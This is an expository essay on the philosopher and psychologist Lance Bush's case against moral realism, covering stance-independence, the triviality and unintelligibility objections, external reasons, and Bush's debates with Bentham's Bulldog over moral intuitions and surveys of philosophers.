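# Lance Bush's arguments against moral realism and stance-independent reasons

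## Lance Bush and the dispute over stance-independent moral facts

Lance Bush is a psychologist and philosopher who argues against moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. Most philosophers who reject realism say that the facts realists believe in do not exist. Bush often makes the more unusual claim that realists of one important kind have never managed to explain what such a fact would be.

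Bush's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a master's degree in philosophy from Tufts University in 2015 and a doctorate in psychology from Cornell University in 2023. Most of Bush's research, including the doctoral dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories: The Indeterminacy of Folk Metaethics* (2023), is about folk metaethics, which asks whether people who have never studied philosophy are moral realists. According to Virginia Tech's *Lance Bush*, a profile from a former teaching post, the difficulty of that question led Bush to work on how researchers could validly measure people's philosophical views. *Endorsements by Lance Bush*, on Plaudit, a site where researchers recommend papers, lists Bush as a lecturer in psychology at Cornell.

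Little of Bush's case against realism is in academic journals. *Publications* lists five papers and chapters by Bush, on subjects from the measurement of aesthetic judgments to suicide terrorism. The arguments about realism appear mainly on a Substack blog and a YouTube channel, both called Lance Independent (a pun on "stance-independent"), and in live discussions on TikTok, comment threads and podcasts. The fullest overview is an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics* (2023). Bush also set out the antirealist position in Embrace The Void's *Moral Antirealism with Lance Bush*. In October 2025, Bush debated the nature of value with Craig Biddle, a follower of Ayn Rand's Objectivism who holds that morality is objective and rests on reality rather than on belief or emotion. Biddle (2025) published the exchange as *Discussing Metaethics with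 Craig Biddle*. Much of this material is spoken, and some is improvised, so it makes sense to allow for loose wording and look for the best version of each argument.

### Metaethics and the question of what is wrong

Philosophers usually divide ethics into three parts. Applied ethics deals with concrete cases, such as whether euthanasia or abortion is permissible. Normative ethics looks for the general principles behind such verdicts. People who agree that murder is wrong, for example, can disagree about why. A utilitarian will point to its consequences for happiness and suffering, a deontologist will say that the act itself breaks a rule people ought to keep, and a virtue ethicist will look to the character of someone who would do it.

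Metaethicists ask whether it is a fact that murder is wrong and, if so, what sort of fact it is. Bush holds that antirealism has no particular consequences for which acts to condemn, and that an antirealist can oppose murder as firmly as anyone. The antirealist does give up the view that this opposition rests on a stance-independent moral fact.

### Stances, and facts that do not depend on them

Bush complains in the Clearer Thinking interview that metaethicists have never met to agree on their terminology. "Objective" is especially ambiguous, and Bush mostly uses it to mean "stance-independent". A stance here means the values, goals, preferences or standards of a real or hypothetical person or group. Bush also applies the word to texts. If someone says that murder is wrong according to a holy book, the book's rules are the stance.

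A stance-independent moral fact is one that is true regardless of anyone's stance. Moral realists believe there are such facts, and moral antirealists do not. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, a realist with whom Bush has argued at length online, illustrates the distinction in *Debate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is true that the blogger has arms whatever anyone thinks or feels about it, whereas whether ice cream is tasty depends on what people think or feel. Realists believe that "murder is wrong" is true in the same way as the claim about the blogger's arms.

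Academic philosophers define stance-independence in much the same way. Terence Cuneo, who teaches at the University of Vermont and defends realism, writes in *Moral Stance-Independence* that a fact is stance-independent if "there is a full metaphysical story about it that is stance-free", meaning that one could fully explain what makes it so without mentioning anybody's attitudes. He counts counterfactual attitudes as well as actual ones, and Bush likewise includes hypothetical people. So if a philosopher holds that murder is wrong because a perfectly informed and impartial person would condemn it, its wrongness still depends on a stance, even though no actual person's opinion is involved and the verdict might never change. Cuneo counts constructivism, the broad family that includes this view, among the positions that reject stance-independence.

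But a moral fact that involves someone's mind isn't necessarily stance-dependent. Most murder victims want to go on living, and a realist may well think that this is part of what makes murder wrong. *Debate* includes a similar reply that if an act is wrong because of what it does to a baby, the baby's reaction is one of the act's effects, not an opinion about whether the act is wrong. The same passage includes a weaker example. Bentham's Bulldog treats the result of a school debate as objective, although the judges' opinions decided who won. This fact fails Cuneo's test, since nobody could explain the result without mentioning those opinions.

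Cuneo's defence of realism relies on fundamental moral facts. Whether a given killing was wrong may depend on what the victim wanted, but a realist holds that the underlying principle, that it is wrong to kill people who want to live, is true regardless of anyone's stance.

### Rules for everyone

Bush distinguishes moral realism from the belief that moral rules apply to everybody. Stance-independence concerns what makes a rule true, while universality concerns whom it covers, and either can occur without the other. People often confuse realism with universality, and Greenberg combined the two in the interview by asking whether realists think that some moral statements are "objectively and universally true".

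Suppose Ann holds that nobody anywhere may commit murder, and that this is so because of her own standards. Her rule covers everyone, but it is still stance-dependent. She can condemn a murder in a country where the locals approve of it, because her judgment doesn't depend on their approval. Conversely, a realist could believe it is a stance-independent fact that bodyguards must risk their lives to prevent a murder, even though this rule binds only bodyguards. Bush compares Ann's kind of position to a taste in food. Someone can think that pineapple tastes good on pizza regardless of what other people think, and nobody would take this for a belief in stance-independent facts about pizza.

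Someone can, without being a realist, say that murder would be wrong even if everyone else approved of it. Under Bush's stricter test, a realist has to think murder would be wrong even if nobody, including the realist, thought so. Even this wording can mislead. Ann can imagine a world in which everybody, including her, has come to approve of murder, and call the murders there wrong by the standards she holds now. That doesn't make her a realist, because she thinks a set of standards makes her verdict true, while a realist thinks something other than anyone's standards does.

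This is why Bush objects to a question realists like to ask, whether it is wrong to torture babies for fun. An antirealist who says yes appears to grant that there are objective moral facts, while one who says no appears to have nothing against torturing babies. Bush calls this "normative entanglement", because the realist has hidden a metaethical question inside a normative one, and he thinks realists should stop doing it. The complaint is fair when the realist treats a plain "yes" as conceding realism. It is weaker against a realist who then asks what makes the answer true, since an antirealist should have something to say about that.

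### Two kinds of realist

Realists disagree among themselves about what a moral fact is, and the main division is between naturalists and non-naturalists.

Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which observation and the sciences can investigate. One naturalist might say that moral facts are facts about what increases happiness and reduces suffering, another that they are facts about what helps people cooperate. On the happiness version, "murder is wrong" is true because murder damages the happiness of the victim and of everyone who has to live in fear of it. Murder does that damage whether or not anybody disapproves, so the fact counts as stance-independent, even though happiness is a state of mind. People might discover that moral facts are facts about happiness, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so a naturalist need not claim that the word "wrong" means "damaging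 to happiness".

Greenberg asks in the interview whether Sam Harris, whose book *The Moral Landscape* argues that science can help answer moral questions, counts as a naturalist. Bush agrees that Harris looks like one, but cautions that Harris finds academic metaethics boring, as Harris admits in a note in the book, and may not accept the label.

Non-naturalists deny that moral facts are identical with natural facts or reducible to them. They can agree that murder is wrong because it kills someone who wanted to live, but they say the wrongness is something further that a complete natural description of the killing would leave out. Bush remarks that it is hard to say more about what non-naturalists have in common, since they are united mostly by a denial. He names Cuneo, Michael Huemer and Russ Shafer-Landau as defenders.

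Non-naturalists think of "murder is wrong" in something like the way many people think of arithmetic. Two plus two equalling four is not something we find in nature, but many people think it is true, that it would be true whatever anyone believed, and that we can know it by reasoning. "Non-natural" here does not mean supernatural. A non-naturalist can be an atheist, and the accounts Bush has in mind do not appeal to God's will.

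### Three kinds of antirealist

If no stance-independent fact makes murder wrong, the question remains what people are doing when they call it wrong. According to *Debate*, a moral statement that is not stance-independently true must be neither true nor false, or false, or true in a way that depends on what someone thinks. The three standard antirealist theories correspond to these options.

Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, so "murder is wrong" is neither true nor false. Expressivism is the main form of non-cognitivism, the wider view that moral claims are not attempts to say something true. An early version is A. J. Ayer's emotivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* cites his comparison of "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of special disapproval. On this account, "murder is wrong"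 amounts to "murder, boo". Other non-cognitivists interpret it as the command "don't murder", which is not true or false either.

Error theorists hold that moral claims are claims about stance-independent facts, and that they are all false because there are no such facts. The usual comparison is with a claim like "a unicorn's horn glows", which is meant to describe the world but is false because there are no unicorns. Error theorists therefore agree with many realists about what "murder is wrong" means, but think it is false. This doesn't make murder morally permissible, because "murder is morally permissible" is also a moral claim, and so is also false on this theory.

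Relativists think that moral claims can be true, but only relative to the standards of a person or group. Bush explains this with the sentence "I am Lance", which is true when Bush says it and false when Greenberg does, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. If moral claims work like that, "murder is wrong" means roughly that murder conflicts with the speaker's standards. It is true when said by someone whose standards forbid murder and false when said by someone whose standards allow it, and the two speakers do not contradict each other. Cultural relativists use a culture's standards instead of the speaker's own.

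Where Bush has the category of relativism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a broader one, non-objectivism, which includes constructivists. The broader category seems right, given how Cuneo and Bush define a stance. If one ideal judge's verdict settles whether murder is wrong, then morality depends on a stance, but the answer need not vary from speaker to speaker.

All of these antirealist theories are partly about language, whereas the dispute with realists is about what facts there are. Bush mentions a paper in which the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that a realist need not make any claim about what moral sentences mean. In principle, someone could believe that ordinary speakers only vent their feelings when they condemn murder, and also that murder is stance-independently wrong. Bush doubts that any philosopher holds both views. But the distinction matters for Bush's own position,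 since Bush denies that there are stance-independent moral facts and also rejects expressivism, error theory and relativism as accounts of what people ordinarily mean. Bush claims that every version of realism, naturalist or non-naturalist, is trivial, false or unintelligible.

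## Whether irreducible normativity and external reasons make sense

Bush argues that realism is trivial, false or unintelligible, and calls this a trilemma. Bush mostly argues that naturalism is trivial and that non-naturalism is unintelligible. Bush argues less often that realism is false, mainly against naturalist theories that Bush considers empirically inadequate. These arguments are separate, so a realist could rebut one without rebutting the others.

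### The triviality objection

On one naturalist theory, moral facts are facts about wellbeing. Bush already accepts that there are facts about wellbeing, including that murder decreases it, and asks what changes when somebody calls these facts moral. Bush likewise asks what anyone is supposed to do with the information if the researcher Oliver Scott Curry is right that morality is about what promotes cooperation within groups. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bush imagines someone who doesn't care about wellbeing or cooperation, and so acknowledges the alleged moral facts but carries on as before.

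Greenberg asked whether the triviality objection was the is-ought gap, the problem of deriving claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. Bush said it wasn't, because the gap is just an instance of the logical rule that a conclusion can't contain anything missing from the premises. The triviality objection is that naturalists have changed the subject, because Bush thought the question was what people should do and they have answered with a description.

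In forum comments, Bush compared naturalism to naming a chair "God". The sentence "God exists" would then be true, and Bush would be a theist, but nobody would have learned anything about religion. Another commenter objected that some naturalists can hardly be stipulating a definition, because they think moral properties are identical with complicated social properties but don't yet know which ones. Bush conceded that naturalists don't think they are stipulating, but maintained that if they only relabel facts, the result is just as trivial.

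That answer seems too quick for naturalists who think of their theory as a discovery. Someone who wanted to do the right thing but didn't know what it was would learn a good deal from a true theory of this kind. Bush can reply that the theory matters to this person only because they already want to do right. But most discoveries matter only to people with some relevant goal. The commenter made a similar point, that mathematics may be true by definition and still be worth having. Bush answered that mathematics is valuable because it serves human purposes, and that a moral system designed to serve them might be valuable too, but would not be realism.

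A better version of the objection doesn't depend on what Bush cares about. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, includes the complaint that realism in Williamson's sense "is not all that self-identified realists have wanted". It cites an argument by Sharon Street, which Williamson disputes, about communities that use "good" for different properties. One community might use the word for whatever increases wellbeing, and another for whatever brings honour to the family. Both can say true things, and the facts they describe may be stance-independent. But according to Street, no standard independent of everybody's attitudes settles which use is better. A naturalist can respond that the two communities are talking about different things, but that doesn't settle which property to act on, and many realists wanted morality to settle it.

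### Over 99% confident

Bush has put the probability that antirealism is true above 99%. The commenter who raised mathematics also asked how that confidence fits with the triviality objection. "Red things are red" is trivial but certainly true, and if some version of naturalism is trivially true, so is realism.

The usual definitions support the commenter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that some moral claims are true. Only some accounts add that the facts must be independent of human thought and practice. A trivial naturalism about wellbeing would meet that condition too.

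Bush did not directly answer the question about the number, but had already agreed that a trivial theory needn't be false. Bush said the real targets were irreducible normativity and external reasons. Irreducible normativity is an "ought" or a "reason" that nobody can analyse in purely descriptive terms. An external reason is a reason to act that a person has regardless of their goals or desires. Bush thinks naturalists aren't trying to defend either of these. Bush, a pragmatist, added that under pragmatism a theory's triviality can help make it false, but said that other people need not share this view of truth.

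So the figure makes sense as confidence that there are no irreducible or external reasons. But Bush defines antirealism as the view that there are no stance-independent moral facts, and the figure is too high for that view unless Bush is also nearly certain that no trivial naturalism is true.

Bush complains that naturalist facts put nobody under any obligation to respond to them, which seems to mean that they lack authority over people who don't care. But Bush also says that this kind of authority makes no sense, and it would be odd to fault a theory for leaving out something unintelligible. Bush's best reply is to direct the objection at people who call themselves realists because they want such authority. Naturalists can't give it to them, and Bush can see that facts about wellbeing don't satisfy these people without having to understand what they want.

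### From "wrong" to a primitive concept

Non-naturalists do claim that moral facts have this authority. In the interview, Bush describes how they respond when someone keeps asking what they mean. They say it is a stance-independent fact that murder is wrong, which means that you shouldn't murder anyone, whether or not murder would promote your goals. "Shouldn't" means that you have a reason not to, and having a reason means that some fact, such as the fact that the victim would die, counts in favour of not doing it. When Bush asks how a fact counts in favour of anything, they say that the concept is primitive, meaning that people can understand it but can't define it in other terms.

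This conversation is imagined, but it fairly represents the literature. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon takes the idea of a reason as primitive. He says that attempts to explain it lead back to the idea of counting in favour, which can only be explained by mentioning reasons again. Derek Parfit takes a similar position in *On What Matters* (2011).

Bush's argument can be set out like this:

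1. Non-naturalists explain "wrong" by what people should do whatever their goals, and explain this "should" by external reasons.
2. They explain a reason as a fact that counts in favour of something.
3. They can't explain "counts in favour" except by going back to reasons, so they call the concept primitive.
4. Someone who lacks the concept therefore can't get it from their explanations.
5. People can feel that they understand an expression that is in fact empty.
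6. So realists need some test that separates real primitive concepts from empty ones.
7. They have no such test.
8. Therefore, they haven't shown that their claims about external reasons mean anything.

The argument can establish at most that nobody has explained the concept to people who lack it. That differs both from the claim that Bush doesn't understand the concept and from the claim that there is nothing to understand. Bush explicitly grants that not understanding a concept doesn't make it unintelligible, and supports the charge of unintelligibility by pointing out that realists don't attempt an explanation. But a failure to explain a concept doesn't show that there is nothing to understand. Bush sometimes stays within this limit, writing on the forum that external reasons "may not even be intelligible", but later in the interview calls the notion of a stance-independent normative fact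 "just conceptually confused". The claim that the notion is confused needs a further argument, for example one that finds a contradiction in it, and steps 1 to 7 don't contain one.

### Every theory needs primitives

Realists can object to step 6 that everyone eventually runs out of definitions. A dictionary defines words with other words, so anyone who keeps asking will eventually get a circular definition or reach a word that has none. Even ordinary words are hard to define. Most people know what "rational" means but would struggle to define it.

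Parfit compares the concept of a reason with the concepts of time, consciousness and possibility. He thinks we can explain such concepts only by getting people to think thoughts that use them. His example is the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. If he is right, step 4 is false, because someone can acquire a concept from examples as well as from definitions. Some realists add that they grasp moral concepts directly, which is an appeal to intuition.

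Bush answers that anyone could defend any nonsense this way. Suppose realists have built a web of meaningless terms, each defined by the others. They would still feel that they understood the terms, and they would still say that the concept was primitive. Bush asks how we could tell this situation from the one realists believe they are in.

It's a good question, but it's less damaging than Bush suggests. One partial test is whether people who use a term agree about new cases and about what follows from what. Philosophers who talk about reasons mostly agree that one reason can outweigh another, and that two exactly similar situations provide the same reasons. This is some evidence that the concept makes sense, though people could also agree on strict rules for using a made-up word. A perfect test is too much to ask, because nobody has one for "possible" or "exists" either. But hardly anyone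 reports being unable to understand possibility or existence. In the comments under Bentham's Bulldog's essay *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an antirealist who argues the same case as Bush draws a related contrast with mathematics, saying that people can explain mathematical facts to one another.

### Reasons as goals and means

When Bush says that someone has a reason to do something, he means that doing it is a means to one of that person's goals. If Greenberg asks why Bush got a glass of water, Bush can say "because I was thirsty". On this account, the statement that Bush has a reason to drink only describes a goal of his and what would achieve it, with nothing irreducibly normative left over. Bush thinks that normative claims in general can be reduced or eliminated in this way.

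In the interview, Bush applies this to a hot stove. Realists may say that the fact that the stove would burn your hand gives you a reason to pull it away, which Bush finds a strange way to talk. He would pull away because it hurts and he doesn't want to be hurt. A creature made of fire, or a person with some interest in touching the stove, might want to leave the hand there, and Bush sees no sense in saying that either should move it.

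Bentham's Bulldog uses the same example to argue for realism in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, claiming that the pain of the stove seems to come with an urge to pull away, and that this urge also seems fitting because the experience is worth avoiding. Bush and Bentham's Bulldog agree about what happens at the stove but disagree about whether "worth avoiding" adds anything to "painful, and something I want to avoid".

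A realist might also object that Bush has mixed up two kinds of reason. When Greenberg asks for Bush's reason for getting the water, he is asking what moved Bush to act, whereas realists are interested in what would justify an action, whether or not it moves anyone. The distinction is real, but Bush's account can accommodate it. Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. The man has a motive to mix it with tonic and drink it. He has no reason to do so in Bush's sense, because drinking petrol won't get him what he wants. We can therefore criticise his choice by appealing only to his goals and the facts.

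Williams's paper is the classic attack on external reasons. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations they already have. His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army, though he hates everything about military life and nothing he wants would lead him to join. Williams thinks the family's claim is false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. He therefore anticipates at least Bush's doubt that anyone can make good sense of such a claim. Williams's view is less restrictive than Bush's brief formula, since he allows deliberation to change what people want, for instance when someone vividly imagines an outcome and stops wanting it.

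Bush's account is a workable theory of how people often use the word "reason". It makes external reasons look dispensable, but it doesn't show that they are unintelligible. Someone who says that Wingrave has a reason to enlist regardless of what he wants is not making a claim about his goals. Bush would need to show that there is no other claim the speaker could be making.

### Reasons for belief

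The strongest argument that there is such a claim comes from reasons for belief. According to *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, someone who looks at the available evidence and concludes that the earth is flat has made an objective mistake and ought to think again. Here, too, one thing counts in favour of another, since evidence supports a belief. If we understand evidential support without defining it, we may already have the concept that Bush finds puzzling, and the realist is only extending it from beliefs to actions.

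Bush has written on the forum that there are no good reasons to be a realist about norms in any other domain either. An antirealist who agrees can treat reasons for belief the same way as reasons for action. If you want accurate beliefs, you should follow the evidence because it's a means to that goal. Nearly everyone has this goal, which would explain why the "should" seems unconditional.

Realists reply that wanting the truth doesn't settle how to pursue it, and they use a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it's green and we first observe it before 2030, or if it's blue and we don't observe it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We expect the emeralds we find after 2030 to be green, but someone who reasoned with "grue" would expect them to be blue. That person wants true beliefs as much as we do, and both methods fit all the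 evidence. Most people think that our expectation is the reasonable one, and that it would have been reasonable even if the later emeralds turned out to be blue. If they're right, "reasonable" can't simply mean "leads to the truth".

The antirealist can say that "the evidence really supports this expectation" means "this expectation fits our standards of inductive reasoning". But then someone who reasons with "grue" has different standards and has made no further mistake, which is hard to accept. A realist has to say what makes green the right property to project, and calling this a primitive fact doesn't explain much. Still, the example challenges Bush's view, because almost everybody seems to understand the question of which expectation the evidence really supports, and his account of reasons doesn't yet translate that question into descriptive terms.

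### Indifference to future Tuesdays

*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a blog post, quotes a passage from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about a man whose desires seem irrational in themselves. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he will always prefer great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit calls this preference irrational because it rests on an arbitrary distinction.

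*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* gives a more extreme case, in which a man chooses unimaginable torture every Tuesday until the sun burns out over a pinprick on Monday. He knows exactly what the torture will be like, so he hasn't made a factual error, and he's choosing the best means to what he now wants. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the man is still making a terrible mistake, that only a realist can say so, and that realism is therefore true.

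The obvious reply is that he will regret the choice when Tuesday comes. The essay answers that on the other six days he would regret having chosen the pinprick, so regret counts against both options. In another case, which doesn't involve regret, a person feels agony on the left side of the body as vividly as on the right, and cries out, but doesn't care about the agony on the left.

Bush's remarks about the fire creature suggest Bush would have to respond that if it makes no sense to say a creature with unusual goals should pull its hand away, it also makes no sense to say these people should want something else. Bush could still be horrified by the man's choice and try to stop him. An antirealist can also explain why the case is so compelling. Almost no one is indifferent to agony, and when we imagine the man on Tuesday, we want somebody to have spared him. We would react this way whether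 or not there were external reasons.

This explanation won't satisfy anyone who is sure that the man is making a mistake. The case also bears on whether external reasons are intelligible. A reader who thinks "he has a reason to care about Tuesday, even though he doesn't" seems to have the kind of thought that Parfit said would teach the concept. Bush would have to say that the reader is only expressing a wish that the man cared, or judging him by the reader's own standards. Many readers will deny that this is all they meant.

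The argument gives less support to moral realism itself. In *Debate*, Bentham's Bulldog writes that if there are stance-independent reasons, moral realism is "almost definitely true". *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* gets from such reasons to moral realism by adding impartiality, for example by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. But a reason to avoid my own agony isn't a reason to prevent yours, and the thought experiment only shows how I would choose if I were impartial, without giving me a reason to be impartial. Still, a single external reason of any kind would refute the charge that external reasons make no sense.

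### Denying what one does not understand

If "there are external reasons" is meaningless, so is its negation, and nobody can be 99% sure of a meaningless claim. This looks like a problem for someone who calls realism unintelligible and also rejects it.

Bush can deny that the non-naturalist's sentence states a truth without deciding whether it's false or meaningless. This avoids the inconsistency of calling the same claim both. In Bush's sense, an antirealist only has to lack the belief in stance-independent moral facts, and someone who can't make sense of the idea lacks that belief. Bush could also coherently think that the non-naturalist's claim is probably meaningless, and that if it does mean something, it's almost certainly false.

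Bush has said on the forum that even if there were stance-independent moral facts, Bush would have no motivation to comply with them and would keep acting on personal preferences, though this prediction could be wrong, as Bush admits. But if Bush doesn't know what such a fact would be, it's unclear what Bush imagines being indifferent to. Perhaps Bush means that realists themselves say these facts hold whatever a person's goals are, so learning one need not connect with anything Bush wants.

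A realist can accept all of this. External reasons are supposed to apply to people who don't care about them, so Bush's not caring is no evidence against them. Bush makes the same point about naturalism in the interview, saying it "would be really silly" to infer that moral facts don't exist from not caring about them. Bush's indifference has more force as a practical point. Bush argues that a realist who wants to change someone's behaviour has to appeal to what that person values, just as an antirealist does, since a person can accept a moral fact and ignore it. This is probably true of Bush, but it's less clearly true of people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, because they would have a motive to act on the moral facts they accept.

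## Whether intuitions support moral realism

The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is a problem for Bush only if readers agree that he is making a mistake. Much of the case for realism depends on similar judgments. Realists describe something horrible, report that it seems wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and take this as a reason to believe that it is. The philosopher Michael Huemer supplied the theory of knowledge behind this method. Matthew Adelstein, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, has used the method against Bush in a long exchange of essays and comments.

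### The argument from how things seem

Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism is that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it unless other evidence defeats it. A seeming is different from a belief, since two lines in a visual illusion can still seem unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they match. Huemer thinks there are intellectual appearances as well as sensory ones, and philosophers usually call the intellectual ones intuitions. Adelstein's examples in *Debate* include the law of non-contradiction and the belief that nothing can have a colour without a shape. Nobody established these by looking, and he thinks we're justified in believing them because they seem right.

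In *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, Adelstein applies the principle to morality. It seems to him that torturing infants for fun is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if everyone thought otherwise. The case that first convinced him of realism is one in which a tyrannosaur rips out another dinosaur's throat, before anyone had moral beliefs. It seems obvious to him that the victim's agony was bad. Nobody was there to disapprove, so he concludes that the badness can't come from disapproval. He says antirealists get the explanation backwards, since we think pain is bad because it is bad.

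He finds the same assumption in ordinary moral doubt. Someone who wonders whether it's wrong to eat meat seems to be trying to discover the answer, which would make no sense if the answer were whatever she decided. This example is less persuasive than the others, because people also agonise over which career to choose, and few of them suppose that a stance-independent fact settles it. Their doubt still makes sense, because they can be wrong about what they value most or about what would achieve it.

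Huemer argues that refusing to trust any intuitions is self-defeating, because the sceptic has to give an argument for it, and we would accept the argument's premises only if they seemed true to us. Adelstein illustrates this with a well-known error about probability. People often judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, and critics cite this as proof that intuition is unreliable. Adelstein asks how the critics know that the judgment is an error, if not by relying on another intuition. They could prove it from the axioms of probability, but then the axioms would have to seem true.

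The charge works against anyone who says that seemings never justify anything, but a critic of moral intuitions doesn't have to say that. The philosopher Peter Markie imagines someone who looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, has the impression that it was planted on April 24, 1914. Phenomenal conservatism implies that this person has some justification for believing it. Huemer accepts this, but points out that any normal adult knows people can't tell a planting date by looking, and that this knowledge defeats the justification. So a critic can accept Huemer's principle and still argue that we have reasons to distrust intuitions about moral realism in particular.

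### Seems to whom?

When another user on the Effective Altruism Forum appealed to how things seem, Bush asked, "Seems that way to who?" Bush reports having no intuition that anything is wrong independently of every stance, and says that, if anything, the opposite seems true. Bush does think that pain is bad, but only in the sense of disliking it and not wanting other people to suffer it. An antirealist commenting under *Debate* goes further and doubts that people have "seemings" of the kind philosophers describe.

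If Bush's report is accurate, phenomenal conservatism supports antirealism for Bush just as it supports realism for Adelstein. Bush doesn't accept the principle, but says that even if it were true, it would at best give people a private source of justification with "little dialectical force". Adelstein's intuition might make it reasonable for Adelstein to be a realist without giving Bush much reason to become one.

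Seemings are usually less private than this suggests. If a friend tells me she saw a fox in the garden, I have evidence of a fox even though I didn't see it. Bush made a similar comparison in defending Adelstein. A forum user thought that by "morally correct" Adelstein just meant "agrees with my intuitions". Bush replied that Adelstein was treating intuition as a way of finding out moral facts, much as someone might argue that trees exist because he and most other people can see them.

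The trouble with the comparison is that we know roughly how eyes detect trees, and some realists admit that they need a similar account of how we detect moral truths. In *Is Morality Objective?*, Philip Goff complains that most believers in objective morality, Huemer included, don't face up to their obligation to explain how we know about it. Goff himself connects moral knowledge with mystical experience, a proposal Bush is unlikely to accept. Adelstein more modestly thinks that evolution made us intelligent and we then worked out the moral truths, as we did with mathematics. As evidence, he mentions moral beliefs that don't obviously help anyone survive, such as the belief that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one outcome beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. But an antirealist can explain that belief too, because a consistent ranking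 is useful to people who want to act on their preferences, whether or not those preferences are about morality.

Adelstein also has a version of Huemer's principle that covers other people's intuitions. His "Wise Phenomenal Conservatism" holds that if something seems true to competent observers after careful reflection, the rest of us have some reason to believe it. Under this principle, Bush has to give Adelstein's intuition some weight, and Adelstein has to do the same for Bush's unless he can show that Bush isn't competent.

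Bush also objects that there's no good way to resolve a conflict between seemings. Two people who disagree about whether a stick in the water is bent can take it out and look, but Bush and Adelstein have no similar way to settle their disagreement. Intuitionists can reply that we test an intuition by seeing how well it fits with our other intuitions, and that philosophers settle most things this way, if they settle them at all. That helps when two people share enough other intuitions. But Bush also rejects stance-independent reasons for belief, which would have been the natural place to start looking for common ground.

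One realist told Bush on the forum that arguments are like invitations. People can decline an argument if they don't find its premises plausible, but that doesn't make it a bad argument. Bush replied that realists often go further, calling realism common sense, describing antirealists as radical sceptics, and expecting them to bear the burden of proof. Those claims do depend on whether most people share the intuition and whether it is about realism.

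### What a "yes" concedes

Normative entanglement makes it hard to tell whether people are reporting a moral intuition or a realist one. When the question is "Is torturing babies wrong?", realists take a "yes" as a concession to realism, and audiences hear a "no" as indifference to torture. If Bush asks what "wrong" means, he seems to need to think about whether to torture babies. He therefore agrees that torturing babies is wrong but denies that a stance-independent fact makes it so.

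Realists add "even if everyone approved" to exclude people who think wrongness depends on approval. But Ann, the antirealist who condemns murder everywhere by her own standards, can sincerely agree that murder would be wrong even if everyone approved, because she judges the imagined world by her current standards.

People do the same thing with rules they know are human inventions, so this isn't a trick. A commenter under *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* imagines that the Nazis won the war, abolished baseball, and forced everyone to play football under the name "baseball". It still wouldn't be true that you kick the ball in baseball, because we use the word to mean our own game even when we describe that world. A statement about rules that people made up can therefore stay true in a world where everyone would deny it.

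Adelstein's wording also varies. In one passage of *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, he counts you as a realist if you think torturing infants is wrong and would be wrong even if no one else thought it was. Bush meets that condition, because "no one else" doesn't cover Bush's own stance. Elsewhere Adelstein writes "even if no one thought it was", which covers everyone in the imagined world but not the present attitudes of the person imagining it.

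The dinosaur case has the same gap. Nobody alive at the time disapproved of the killing, but the reader does. The dying dinosaur also hated what was happening to it, so someone who thinks pain is bad because the sufferer minds it can agree that this pain was bad. Bush says that a realist has to think pain would be bad even if neither the person judging nor the sufferer thought so, and he doubts that most people believe this. Adelstein comes closer with the case of a person who feels agony on the left side of the body but doesn't care about it. But this case is much stranger than that of a tortured infant, and Huemer himself says we should be less confident in our intuitions about scenarios we have difficulty vividly imagining.

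Realists would do better to ask what makes torturing infants wrong, and whether a full answer has to mention anyone's attitudes, including those of the person answering. That question isn't entangled with whether torturing infants is wrong. Many realists would say that the infant's agony makes it wrong and that their own disapproval has nothing to do with it. An antirealist can say that she disapproves because of the agony, but that the agony counts against the act only by her standards. Nearly everybody agrees that torturing infants is wrong, but that judgment is compatible with both theories, and it's much less obvious which theory is right.

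### Counting heads

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions need independent confirmation when people disagree about them and there is no separate reason to prefer one side. In response, Adelstein tried to show that few people disagree by asking on Twitter whether torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if no one thought it was, and 82.6% said it would be.

This poll is weak evidence for realism. People who answer a philosophy blogger's poll aren't a random sample, and Ann could have been among the 82.6%. If the intuition is as obvious as Adelstein says, it is surprising that more than one in six didn't agree. He is nevertheless "supremely confident" that ordinary people would side with him. Bush, however, cites studies in which most non-philosophers chose antirealist answers.

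Professional philosophers are at least more likely to know what the question means. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, up from about 56% in 2009, while 26% accepted or leaned towards antirealism. Adelstein thinks these results should worry users of LessWrong, a discussion forum where he finds many people supremely confident in antirealism. He put his own confidence in realism at 85%.

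Bush takes the survey "more as evidence of problems in the field" than as a reason to trust the experts. People already inclined towards realism may be more likely to become philosophers. Realism may also be in fashion, since philosophers have told Bush that most of the profession was antirealist a few decades ago. And Bush thinks analytic philosophers use bad methods, including trusting intuition too much. This last point matters most here. If philosophers are realists because realism seems true to them, the survey shows that many philosophers have the intuition but doesn't provide a second argument for realism.

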